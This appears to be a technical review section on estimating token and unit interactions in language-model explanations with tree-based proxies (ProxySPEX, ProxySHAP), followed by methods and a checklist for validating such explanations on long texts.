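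$$\mathrm{DSR}(k)=\frac1k\sum_{S\in\mathcal F_k}\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\mathbf 1\{S\setminus\{i\}\in\mathcal F_k\}.$$

Their example has four groups.

| Group in the top four | Groups left after removing one unit | Share of those in the top four |
|---|---|---|
| no units | none | 1 (by convention) |
| {1} | no units | 1 |
| {2} | no units | 1 |
| {1, 3} | {1} and {3} | 1/2 |

The average is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1/2)/4 = 7/8.

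Butler and colleagues measured the rate on real models by running SPEX on film reviews and captioned images until its explanations reached a faithfulness R² above 0.9. The rate was consistently above 80%.

That figure is slightly inflated, because a single unit scores 1 whenever the average score is among the top coefficients. A list made up mostly of single units would therefore score well regardless of its larger groups. The staircase rate is more informative. It is the share of groups that can be built from the empty set one unit at a time, with every intermediate group on the list, and it was nearly 100% on both tasks. The strictest measure requires every subset of a group to be on the list. It fell somewhat as the list grew longer, but Butler and colleagues still consider it strong support for hierarchy.

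A reason to expect this pattern is that an effect that requires several words to be visible together has Fourier coefficients of equal size for every subset of those words, so its direct subset rate is 1. Redundancy, where any one of several words is enough, also gives every subset a nonzero coefficient. The Fourier coefficients can therefore be hierarchical even if the smaller groups have no effect when everything else is hidden.

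### How a tree builds up a group

A decision tree predicts a score through a series of tests. Each test checks whether one unit is visible and sends the mask down one of two branches. Each path ends in a leaf, which holds a fixed prediction. The training program grows the tree greedily, choosing for each test the unit that best separates high scores from low ones among the masks that reach that test, without considering later tests.

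With random masks, the average score when unit $i$ is hidden minus the average when it is visible is $2F(\{i\})$. The first test therefore goes to the unit with the largest coefficient of its own. After a test of unit $i$, the difference that another unit $j$ makes becomes

$$2\big[F(\{j\})+F(\{i,j\})\big]\quad\text{or}\quad 2\big[F(\{j\})-F(\{i,j\})\big],$$

depending on whether $i$ is hidden or visible on that branch.

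In the earlier example, the coefficients were −0.5 for "never", 0 for "fails" and 2 for the pair. At the start, "fails" makes no difference on average, so the program tests "never". After that test, "fails" makes a difference of 4 points on one branch and −4 on the other. The pair's coefficient affects the choice of test only once one of its members is on the path, and a triple's only once two of its members are.

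Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian (2024), in *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators*, worked out when this procedure succeeds. The main condition is that the groups with nonzero coefficients can be ordered so that each adds at most one unit that hasn't appeared before. If this condition holds, the score depends on only $s$ of the $n$ units, and the coefficients don't happen to cancel out, a greedily grown tree needs a number of runs proportional to $2^s\log n$. If the condition fails, the error stays large until the number of runs grows exponentially with $n$.

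Their theorem assumes yes-or-no inputs that are independent and equally likely to take either value. Tan and colleagues say this is unlikely to describe any real dataset, but ProxySPEX draws its masks in exactly this way. Their condition is also looser than the hierarchy that Butler and colleagues measured. For example, coefficients for {1}, {2} and {1, 2, 3} satisfy the condition without any pairs, even though the triple would add nothing to the direct subset rate.

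### From random masks to about 200 terms

ProxySPEX starts by running the model on masks that hide or show each unit at random. For 100 units, the largest budget that Butler and colleagues tested, $8n\log_2 n$, comes to

$$8\times100\times\log_2 100\approx5{,}315$$

runs, which take about nine minutes at a tenth of a second each, compared with 52 minutes for SPEX.

The formula is a rule of thumb borrowed from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. Butler and colleagues say the theory doesn't directly apply. The number of runs the formula gives grows much faster with text length than the number SPEX needs. For 1,000 units, the formula gives 79,726 runs, while SPEX takes 43,008. On very long texts, ProxySPEX therefore saves runs only if it does well with a smaller multiple of $n\log_2 n$.

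Butler and colleagues next train gradient-boosted trees, a series in which each tree learns to predict the errors left by those before it. Each tree's contribution is scaled down so that no single tree has too much influence. They try 500, 1,000 or 5,000 trees, with depth limited to three, limited to five or unlimited. They choose among these settings by cross-validation, repeatedly training on four-fifths of the runs and testing on the rest.

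ProxySPEX then converts the trees into Fourier coefficients, using a method from Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause (2025), in *SHAP values via sparse Fourier representation*, that is exact for trees. It works upwards from the leaves. A leaf has one coefficient, its prediction, for the group of no units. Where a test of unit $i$ joins two branches, each group $S$ has a coefficient $a$ from the branch where $i$ is hidden and a coefficient $b$ from the branch where it is visible. The combined tree has

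$$F(S)=\frac{a+b}{2},\qquad F(S\cup\{i\})=\frac{a-b}{2}.$$

Take a tree that tests "never" and then "fails", with leaves that match the four scores.

| Part of the tree | No words | "fails" | "never" | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch with "never" hidden (leaves 2 and −2) | 0 | 2 | | |
| Branch with "never" visible (leaves −1 and 3) | 1 | −2 | | |
| Whole tree | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 2 |

The last row matches the coefficients calculated directly from the scores. For an ensemble, the program adds up the coefficients of all the trees.

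A large ensemble can have many coefficients, but most are tiny. Butler and colleagues found that keeping about 200 preserved the faithfulness of the full set on film reviews and captioned images. ProxySPEX can then refit these coefficients by regression on the original runs, keeping the new values only if they lower the cross-validation error. This regression is easy because the trees have already selected the terms, so there are far more runs than terms.

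Two hundred positive and negative coefficients are still a lot for a person to read. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that interactions are harder to understand than single-unit scores, and *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* describes a "persistent semantic gap" in SPEX's explanations.

### Results against LASSO and SPEX

Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on four datasets.

| Dataset | Units | Inputs | Model explained |
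|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 256–512 words | 20 | DistilBERT |
| HotpotQA | 64–128 sentences | 50 | Llama |
| DROP | 256–512 words | 50 | Llama |
| MS-COCO captioned images | 60–85 image patches and words | 50 | CLIP |

CLIP is a model that scores how well an image and a text match. The paper's main text lists two 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama as the models used, but its appendix lists a compressed 3-billion-parameter version.

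On average across the datasets, ProxySPEX predicted the outputs for new masks about 15% to 25% more faithfully than LASSO on single units, depending on the number of runs. The gap widened with more runs because LASSO stopped improving once it had captured what single units can explain.

ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many runs as SPEX, but the saving in time is smaller because training the trees takes much longer than decoding the SPEX masks. ProxySPEX reached the same faithfulness as SPEX about three times as fast on film reviews and five times as fast on captioned images. The saving in time should get closer to tenfold as the model under study gets larger.

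ProxySPEX also did better than LASSO in removal tests, where hiding the units it chose changed the output over 20% more. Choosing the best set of units to hide is a combinatorial problem even when the formula for the score is known. Butler and colleagues rewrite the formula as an integer program with one yes-or-no variable per term, and constraints that set the variable to yes exactly when all the term's units are visible. The formula has so few terms that solving the program takes negligible time.

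On film reviews and on an artificial function with a complete hierarchy, gradient-boosted trees predicted the scores much better than LASSO, a small neural network or a random forest. A random forest averages trees trained separately, which works poorly when the score is a sum of several unrelated effects. Boosting handles such sums better because later trees can fit effects that earlier ones missed.

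### Interactions between attention heads

The units can also be parts of the model. Butler and colleagues used ProxySPEX to study which attention heads work together in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers of 32 heads. They examined three groups of three layers, at the start, middle and end of the model, so each experiment had 96 units. They hid a head by setting its output to zero. The score was the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about US history.

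For each group of layers, they tested 5,000 random sets of heads, close to the $8n\log_2 n$ budget of 5,057. Each test took about 1.7 seconds, so the 5,000 tests took roughly two and a half hours. They then used the fitted formula to choose which heads to keep and measured accuracy on the 111 remaining questions.

At every number of retained heads tested, the models pruned with ProxySPEX were more accurate than those pruned with LASSO or those that kept the best of 5,000 random sets. Butler and colleagues later added in a summary that pruning can even make the model better at this task than the original. But small differences mean little with 111 test questions, because the standard error is about four percentage points for a model that gets 70% right.

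The coefficients also suggested that heads in early layers contribute mostly independently, while interactions matter more in later layers, especially between heads in the same layer. Some of the interaction within layers comes from the experiment itself. When the researchers removed heads, they scaled up the output of the rest of that layer to compensate, so each head's effect depended on how many other heads in its layer remained. They did this in all three groups, so the scaling alone doesn't explain why interactions increase with depth.

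Butler and colleagues also applied the method to training data, with $n = 50{,}000$ training images as the units. Each run trained an image classifier on half the images, and they used existing results from 300,000 such models, which is only about $0.38\,n\log_2 n$. The strongest interactions often linked near-duplicate images or images of different classes with similar shapes, but they judged these similarities by eye.

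### Correcting what the trees miss

ProxySPEX reports the interactions of its trees, so any systematic error in the trees carries over to the explanation. ProxySHAP, which Thies and colleagues introduced in May 2026, estimates that error and adds it back. If $\hat v$ is the score predicted by the proxy, a Shapley or Banzhaf interaction splits exactly into two parts:

$$I_v(S)=I_{\hat v}(S)+I_{v-\hat v}(S).$$

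ProxySHAP calculates the proxy's interaction $I_{\hat v}(S)$ exactly. It estimates the remainder, called the residual, from the differences between the actual and predicted scores, using the estimator from SHAP-IQ.

Witter, Liu and Musco (2025) developed this approach for single units in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*. Its random error depends on the size of the proxy's mistakes instead of the size of the scores. If the mistakes are typically a tenth as large as the scores, the estimator needs about a hundredth as many runs for the same accuracy. Running every possible mask gives an exact result, however poor the proxy is.

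With fewer masks, the correction can still be biased. Trees fit the runs they were trained on unusually well, so correcting them with the same runs underestimates their errors. Witter and colleagues avoid this by training on some of the runs, correcting with the others, and then swapping the parts. Thies and colleagues use the same runs for both because splitting them made the estimated interactions less accurate in their tests, evidently because training on fewer runs reduced accuracy more than the bias did.

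### Reading the interactions leaf by leaf

A tree of depth $d$ can have up to about $4^d$ Fourier coefficients, because it can have $2^d$ leaves and the units on the path to each leaf have $2^d$ subsets. ProxySHAP skips the Fourier step and sums each leaf's contribution directly.

Suppose a leaf predicts the score $c$, and its path tests every unit in the group $S$. Let $h$ be the number of units in $S$ that the path requires to be hidden. Among the other units on the path, let $a$ be the number required to be visible and $b$ the number required to be hidden. The leaf contributes

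$$(-1)^h\,c\,w,$$

with

$$w_{\text{Banzhaf}}=\frac{1}{2^{a+b}},\qquad w_{\text{Shapley}}=\frac{1}{(a+b+1)\binom{a+b}{a}}.$$

The weight $w$ is the share of backgrounds, under each measure's own weighting, that satisfy the rest of the path. Leaves whose paths don't test all of $S$ contribute nothing.

In the four-leaf tree, $a$ and $b$ are both zero, so the leaves' contributions to the interaction between "never" and "fails" sum to 2 + 2 + 1 + 3 = 8, as before. In a larger tree, a leaf might predict 6 when "never", "fails" and "impress" are visible and "acting" is hidden. Then $a=b=1$, and the leaf adds 6/4 = 1.5 to the pair's Banzhaf interaction and 6/6 = 1 to its Shapley interaction.

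The time for one interaction is proportional to the number of nodes in the trees. Finding all the pairs also takes little computation, because a leaf at depth ten contains only 45 of them. A full tree of that depth has 1,024 leaves, so it needs at most 46,080 updates, compared with a bound of 1,048,576 Fourier coefficients. A full tree doubles in size with each extra level, so "polynomial time" here means polynomial in the number of nodes, not in the depth.

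In tests on nine datasets, reading the leaves was between 2 and more than 10,000 times as fast as going through Fourier coefficients. The exception was third-order interactions in trees of depth three, where the Fourier method was sometimes slightly faster.

Skipping the Fourier step also removes the need to discard small coefficients. In the comparison by Thies and colleagues, ProxySPEX kept just enough coefficients to account for 95% of their total squared size. But a Shapley interaction adds up coefficients from many larger groups, so omitting many small ones can matter. Raising the cutoff brought ProxySPEX's results closer to ProxySHAP's, but they took longer to compute.

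### When the correction helps

Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 units, because the random error in the residual estimate can outweigh the bias that the correction removes.

They base this advice partly on 32 datasets of tabular data, where the units are columns such as age or income. For Shapley interactions between pairs, the correction still helped with 90 units when the budget was large. For triples, it made the estimates worse above 30 units, even with large budgets. The correction was less useful for Banzhaf interactions. With 35,000 runs, it stopped improving the estimates for pairs at about 35 units.

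The correction also takes longer to compute because it gives nonzero values to almost every possible group, while the trees give them only to groups that appear together on a path. ProxySHAP would therefore normally run without the correction on a document with hundreds of words. This version is close to ProxySPEX, but with faster extraction and no discarded coefficients.

### Results on 54 datasets and CLIP

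Thies and colleagues compared ProxySHAP with ProxySPEX, KernelSHAP-IQ, SHAP-IQ, SVARM-IQ and permutation sampling on 54 datasets. They explained 30 predictions per dataset and measured the squared error in the estimated interactions relative to the squared size of the true ones. ProxySHAP generally had the lowest error with both few and many runs, often by several orders of magnitude. KernelSHAP-IQ sometimes had lower error for pairwise interactions among about 30 units when it had enough runs.

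This evidence is weaker for language models, because only one of the 54 datasets contains text, and its film reviews have 14 tokens each. Most of the others are tabular.

The results may also be biased, as Thies and colleagues acknowledge. In 24 of the datasets, the model being explained was itself made of gradient-boosted trees, which a proxy made of trees has an obvious advantage in imitating. They chose these models because the true interactions of a large tree model can be calculated exactly, while any other model would usually need a run on every mask. The possible bias is therefore concentrated in the large inputs. Of the 25 datasets with more than 25 units, 24 use boosted trees, and the other uses a neural network that classifies molecules, with 35 units.

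Thies and colleagues point out that ProxySHAP kept its advantage on models that aren't made of trees, including image classifiers and artificial functions with 70 and 90 units. But the artificial functions are also favourable cases, because each is a sum of effects that require several units to be visible together, and such effects give every subset a nonzero Fourier coefficient.

The experiment with CLIP is more relevant to long inputs. It used 200 images with captions, divided into roughly 60 to 72 image patches and words, and estimated Faith-Banzhaf interactions between pairs of these units with budgets of 1,000 to 100,000 runs. The researchers then added or removed units in order of importance and measured how quickly CLIP's score changed. ProxySHAP without the correction gave better results for the computing time than either ProxySPEX or the linear regression used in earlier work. Adding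 the correction made ProxySHAP take about ten times as long without improving the estimates.

The regression works worst when there are few runs. With 72 units there are 2,628 single units and pairs, so 1,000 runs can't determine all the terms. In a separate test on 30 images, ProxySHAP also predicted CLIP's scores well with far fewer runs than ProxySPEX. That test's R² compares the errors with the squared scores instead of their variation around the average, so a constant guess can score above zero. Its values therefore aren't comparable with the faithfulness R² of the other studies.

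The tree settings affected accuracy considerably. On tabular data with more than 1,000 units, 2,000 trees of depth three were more accurate at every budget than the default 100 trees of depth six. ProxySPEX didn't improve with the same change. All three methods, including the one from Witter and colleagues, are available in shapiq, an open-source library.

### When the parts have no effect alone

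Greedy trees have trouble with interactions between tokens that make no difference individually. Changing two of the scores for "never" and "fails" produces such a case.

| Visible | Original score | Parity score |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 2 | 2 |
| "never" only | −1 | −2 |
| "fails" only | −2 | −2 |
| both | 3 | 2 |

The new score depends only on whether the number of visible words is even or odd (its parity). The average score is (−2 + 2)/2 = 0 with "never" visible and (2 − 2)/2 = 0 with it hidden. The same is true of "fails", so testing either word first appears useless, even though testing both would predict the score perfectly. LASSO on single units also fails here.

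In a 100-unit text, the program would choose its first test based on chance differences in the sample. A random choice picks one of the two words once in 50 tries, and the other word's effect then becomes clear. Boosting trains hundreds or thousands of trees, so it may well find a pair by luck. Larger groups are much harder to find. If the score depends on the parity of five words, a path must test four of them before the fifth makes any difference, and four random choices are all among the five words only about once in 784,000 tries.

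Butler and colleagues confirmed the problem by fitting boosted trees to artificial functions that had ten coefficients, each for a random group of five units. The trees predicted these functions poorly. SPEX should do well on them, because it decodes each coefficient separately and ten coefficients would rarely share a bin.

Exact parity is probably rare in language. Two negations can cancel out, but seldom exactly, and a small imbalance is enough for a tree to make its first split. In the original scores, "never" has a coefficient of −0.5. With 5,315 random masks, an irrelevant word would have an apparent coefficient of only about 0.03 by chance. Weaker effects need more runs. Tan and colleagues prove that the minimum number grows with the inverse square of the effect's size, so halving the coefficient of "never" would quadruple it.

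The high staircase rates suggest that most strong interactions have such a starting point, at least in film reviews and captioned images. Butler and colleagues didn't report these rates for HotpotQA or DROP, where the answer may depend on combining several facts. If a question needs three sentences together, each sentence still has its own coefficient, so the trees can find the group. Counting questions, which DROP includes, may be harder for the trees.

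## Checking an explanation that could not be computed in full

An exact Shapley or Banzhaf interaction for a 100-unit text would take $2^{100}$ runs, so nobody can compare an estimate with the true value. Researchers can still test a method on problems with known answers. They can also test a particular explanation by hiding more of the text and checking whether the score changes as expected. Both checks can miss errors on long texts.

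### Short inputs with exact answers

The most direct check is to run every mask on a short input, which is practical up to about 25 units. This limit is on the number of units, so the check can also be run on large models. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, computed every interaction among the words of an instruction for models with up to 13 billion parameters, leaving the system prompt unmasked.

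Comparing estimates with exact values can reveal sampling error and programming mistakes, and the exact values come from a real model with its irregularities. But short inputs are easier to approximate than long ones. Running the model 5,000 times covers 31% of the possible masks for a 14-token review and almost none of those for a 100-unit text, while the number of triples rises from 364 to 161,700. A method can therefore do well on the review because it sampled a large share of the masks, so its accuracy there is weak evidence of how well it will do on the longer text.

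Short inputs can also show whether a check that needs less computation is reliable. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) fits a stand-in model to graphs with up to 20 nodes, then relates the model's R² on test masks to the accuracy of its Shapley values and pair interactions. If R² and accuracy rise together on short inputs, R² is more credible on long ones, where it may be the only check available.

The structure of some models makes exact calculation possible for larger inputs. *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) uses exact values for graphs of 20 to 40 nodes. In a graph network with few layers, only nearby nodes can affect one another, so many of the interactions must be zero. The same is not true of language models, because attention can connect tokens at any distance.

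### Functions with planted interactions

A researcher can also invent a function with chosen interactions, so that the right answer is known for an input of any length. Thies and colleagues do this by drawing Möbius coefficients at random. Such functions are good for testing a method's search, for example whether it can find one planted triple among 161,700 possible triples.

The result depends heavily on what the researcher plants. Boosted trees do well on random Möbius coefficients but badly on parity functions. The 2024 Möbius method from Kang and colleagues worked far better in simulations than on real models. A harder test would add thousands of weak interactions to the strong ones and include some groups whose members have no effect individually.

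### Models trained on a grammar

A third approach is to train a real network on a task that only one rule can solve. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, trained small networks to tell well-formed strings from slightly corrupted ones. In one artificial language, the first two symbols had to match and the rest were random. In another, two kinds of bracket had to be correctly nested. The networks reached 100% accuracy, so they must have used the rule, and the rule determines which symbols have to interact.

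For each symbol, Jumelet and Zuidema ranked its interactions with all the others and checked how high its correct partner ranked. A score of 1 means the partner always came first, and random rankings score about 0.5. They then applied the same measure to a RoBERTa model fine-tuned to judge whether English sentences are acceptable, using each word's grammatical parent as its correct partner.

| Method | Matching symbols: zero vector | Matching symbols: samples from valid strings | Brackets: zero vector | Brackets: other bracket type | English: zero vector | English: random words |
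|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint drop | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Shapley interaction | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.70 |

The columns show what replaced the hidden symbols. A zero vector is a token representation with every number set to zero. Calculating the joint drop for a pair takes just two scores and no sampling of masks. With zero vectors, it still did no better than chance on the matching symbols, so the error comes from the replacement and better sampling can't fix it.

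The best replacement for brackets uses the rule that paired brackets must be of the same type, so changing both brackets of a pair to the other type leaves the string well formed, while changing only one breaks it. Natural language has no equivalent, and in English the zero vector did better than random words. Jumelet and Zuidema call the difficulty of applying such results to natural language the "Attribution Generalisation problem".

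Their tests also covered only pairs, in strings of at most 20 symbols and sentences of at most 14 tokens. Even in that range, scores fell as sentences got longer. The correlation was −0.38 for the joint drop when padding tokens were used as replacements. They attribute this to the larger number of possible partners. But the measure already divides each rank by the number of candidates, so the interactions may really match grammar less well in longer sentences.

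Other researchers plant a shortcut in the training data of an ordinary language model, such as a word that always signals one label. This works on longer and more natural text, but the correct explanation is known only for the planted shortcut.

### Longer spans hide more text

The usual check on a particular explanation of a long text is a removal test such as comprehensiveness. Hiding more text generally lowers the model's score more, so the test favours long spans. The invented figures below show that correcting for length can reverse a ranking.

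| Hidden span | Words | Fall in probability | Fall per word | Average fall for random spans of that length | Fall above random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the most populous county in the USA" | 7 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| "Los Angeles County" | 3 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.26 |

The longer span ranks first by the raw drop in the model's output, and also after subtracting the drop for random spans. Ranking by the drop per word puts the shorter span first.

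Dividing by length can overcorrect. Adding "the" to a span lowers its score per word even if "the" has no effect on the prediction, and a probability can't keep falling once it is near zero. Ray Choudhury and colleagues divide by the number of hidden tokens and find that their larger annotated spans generally score lower than their smaller ones. They attribute this to extra words in the larger spans, but dividing by length also tends to produce this pattern. Their comparison with random phrases is more informative because those phrases have the same length distribution as the annotated spans.

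Another solution is to hide equal amounts of text, as Sun and colleagues did when comparing single tokens, token pairs and span pairs. DeYoung and colleagues average the fall over several fixed amounts of removed text to make documents of different lengths comparable.

### Normalising the removal curve

Many studies remove tokens one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and average the fall in the score over all the steps. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show that the best achievable average differs greatly between models. On short Yelp reviews it was about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. They therefore rescale the average $A$ using the lowest and highest values that any removal order can produce:

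$$A_{\text{norm}}=\frac{A-A_{\min}}{A_{\max}-A_{\min}}.$$

If both minimums are zero, the first model's average of 0.25 becomes 0.83 and the second's average of 0.40 becomes 0.50, so the ranking reverses.

Rescaling matters mainly for comparisons between models. Across five datasets, rankings based on the original and rescaled comprehensiveness scores had a correlation of 0.25 to 0.93 when they ranked models, and 0.81 to 0.99 when they ranked explanation methods applied to the same model. Rescaling is therefore usually unnecessary for choosing between explanation methods for one model.

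Finding the limits is also a combinatorial problem. Edin and colleagues try every removal order for texts of up to 12 words, which means 479 million orders for a 12-word text. Those orders produce only 4,096 different masks, so storing each mask's score would keep the number of model runs manageable. For longer texts they use beam search, which extends only the most promising orders at each step. Keeping five orders was usually enough, and a 100-word text took about a minute with BERT. News articles required 1,000 orders, perhaps because some words have an effect only when removed together, though Edin and colleagues haven't confirmed this.

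### Redundant evidence

Removal tests also give low scores to correct explanations when the evidence is redundant. One of Edin and colleagues' toy models adds 0.7 to its output if either of two words is visible and 0.3 if either of two others is. Removing the words one at a time in the best order lowers the output by a total of 0, 0.7, 0.7 and 1.0 after each step, an average of 0.6. If each pair counts only when both words are visible, the best average is 0.925. Normalising corrects for this difference.

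Suppose an explanation lists only one of two copies of a decisive fact. Removing the listed copy doesn't change the prediction, so comprehensiveness is zero, but keeping only that copy preserves the prediction, so sufficiency is perfect. Using both tests reveals this problem. Ray Choudhury and colleagues found that the two tests disagreed strongly in 4% of cases and moderately in 13%.

A more direct solution is to hide the suspected copies separately and together. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, do this with the image and the text given to a vision-language model. If $D_A$ and $D_B$ are the falls from hiding each part and $D_{AB}$ is the fall from hiding both, they credit the first part with

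$$\phi_A=\tfrac12\,(D_A+D_{AB}-D_B).$$

Two copies of a fact worth 5 points have $D_A=D_B=0$ and $D_{AB}=5$, so each gets 2.5 points instead of zero. However, two parts that are useful only together have $D_A=D_B=D_{AB}=5$ and also get 2.5 points each. The interaction $D_A+D_B-D_{AB}$ distinguishes the two cases, since it is −5 for the copies and 5 for the complementary parts. It can be computed from the same runs, so there is no reason to leave it out.

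This works only for groups that someone already suspects, and a search that starts by hiding single units can miss both copies.

### What replaces the hidden text

Masked text is unlike anything most models saw in training. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives the example of a model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. Hiding the word always produces the same input, a lone mask token, which the model never saw during this training. The word's importance then depends partly on the arbitrary response to that token, which can vary with the model's random starting weights.

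One experiment compared ways of removing tokens by removing 20%, 50% or 80% of them from sentences and measuring the accuracy of BERT and RoBERTa. The most reliable methods were substituting a mask token and blocking attention to the hidden positions. Accuracy was up to 10.45 percentage points lower with zero vectors than with mask tokens, and up to 4.72 points lower when tokens were deleted than when attention to them was blocked. Averaging over plausible replacements from a language model was often more than 10 points worse than the best method.

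Filling the gaps with natural text can hide a word's importance. In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) studied a method that uses BERT to replace each hidden word. BERT often restores a predictable word, such as "to" in "never fails to impress", so the word gets almost no importance even if the classifier depends on it. Across six measures and three datasets, they found no evidence that the method was better than deleting words. The earlier evidence in its favour came from a test that also filled gaps with BERT, which gave the method an advantage.

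*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) recommends comparing explanations only under identical perturbations. This makes the comparison consistent but doesn't make the chosen replacement for the occluded tokens neutral. The model's vocabulary may also limit the choice. For example, GPT-2 has no mask or padding token, so Edin and colleagues used its end-of-text token.

Hase and colleagues' main remedy is to train the model on masked examples as well as ordinary ones. This raised accuracy on masked text by up to 22.9 points and nearly eliminated the differences between replacements. Accuracy on ordinary text fell by only 0.7 points on average. But the resulting explanations apply to the retrained model, not the original.

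Their experiments also showed how much unfamiliar inputs can inflate removal scores. One baseline tried random sets of tokens and kept whichever scored best on the test. Its comprehensiveness was up to 24 points lower on models trained with masked text than on the original models, where it beat LIME on sufficiency for most datasets. A good removal score can therefore come from finding a mask that the model happens to handle strangely.

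Sridhar, Xue and Wong suggest correcting the model's output when retraining isn't possible (*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, 2026). They measure bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on masked and full inputs. To reduce it, they replace the logits $z$ with $Wz+b$, choosing $W$ and $b$ so that predictions on masked inputs match those on full inputs. With four classes, the correction has only 20 parameters. It reduced the bias on medical questions given to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and in many of their tests it did as well as remedies that need more computation.

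The correction encourages the original prediction even when the mask hides the evidence for it, so it could remove some real effects of occlusion along with the bias. If the score is a logit, a single correction also does little for interactions, because the constant $b$ cancels in the subtraction, leaving only a mixture of the interactions for different classes.

### Random masks and nearly complete text

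Sridhar and colleagues found that the bias depends strongly on how much of the input is hidden. A correction fitted with half the input hidden worked less well than separate corrections for each amount. This is a reason to be cautious about faithfulness R², which researchers usually measure on masks that hide about half the units.

Most readers want to know why the model gave its answer to the complete text, but uniformly drawn test masks usually hide about half of it. For a 100-unit text, 96% of such masks hide between 40 and 60 units. The chance of hiding five or fewer is about 6 in $10^{23}$, so even 10,000 test masks will almost certainly include none that leave the text nearly complete.

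An explanation can fit uniform masks well and still fail on masks that hide only a few units, as an extreme invented case shows. Suppose a model adds 10 points to its score only when ten particular units are all visible. Each of the other 90 units adds or subtracts 0.42 points, half of them in each direction. An explanation that gets the 90 units right but misses the group of ten has an R² of 0.98 on uniform masks, because all ten units are visible in only one of every 1,024 masks on average. On masks that hide three units, it accounts for about 2% of the variation, even after correcting for its constant error. Ordinary occlusion would reveal the group immediately, since hiding any of its members lowers the score by 10 points.

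A high R² is still useful for Banzhaf interactions, which average over the same masks. The squared errors in the Fourier coefficients add up to the average squared prediction error. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores, the error in any Banzhaf interaction of order $k$ is therefore at most

$$2^k\,\sigma\sqrt{1-R^2}.$$

With $\sigma=2$ and an R² of 0.95, this limit is 1.8 points for a pair and 3.6 for a triple. These are worst cases, but an R² of 0.95 doesn't guarantee that a particular interaction is accurate. For Shapley interactions and interactions in the full text, a high R² on uniform masks is much weaker evidence of accuracy.

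It helps to draw the number of hidden units first, with every number equally likely, because about 5% of the masks for a 100-unit text then hide one to five units. It is simpler to test on two sets of masks, one drawn uniformly and one that hides only a few units.

### A short procedure

The following checks suit an explanation of a 100-unit text based on 5,315 random masks. At 0.1 seconds a run, the original estimate and the checks together take about half an hour, most of it spent repeating the estimate.

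1. **Test on held-out masks.** Run 500 uniform masks and 500 masks that hide one to five units, none of them used to fit the explanation. Report R² and the typical error in points for each set separately.
2. **Repeat the estimate with different random seeds.** Draw new masks and fit the explanation again, for three estimates in all. Keep the groups that appear every time, and report the range of their values. Agreement rules out an unlucky sample, but it can't reveal an error that all the samples share.
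3. **Occlude the reported groups directly.** For ten groups of up to three units, hiding every combination within each group takes at most 71 runs, including one on the full text. Compare each score with the explanation's prediction for the same mask. An averaged interaction can legitimately differ from the interaction in the full text, so comparing those two numbers isn't a fair test.
4. **Add controls.** Do the same for ten random groups of matching sizes, then repeat both sets with another way of hiding text. This takes at most 210 more runs. Drop any group whose interaction is no larger than those of the random groups, and report any whose interaction changes sign with the replacement.
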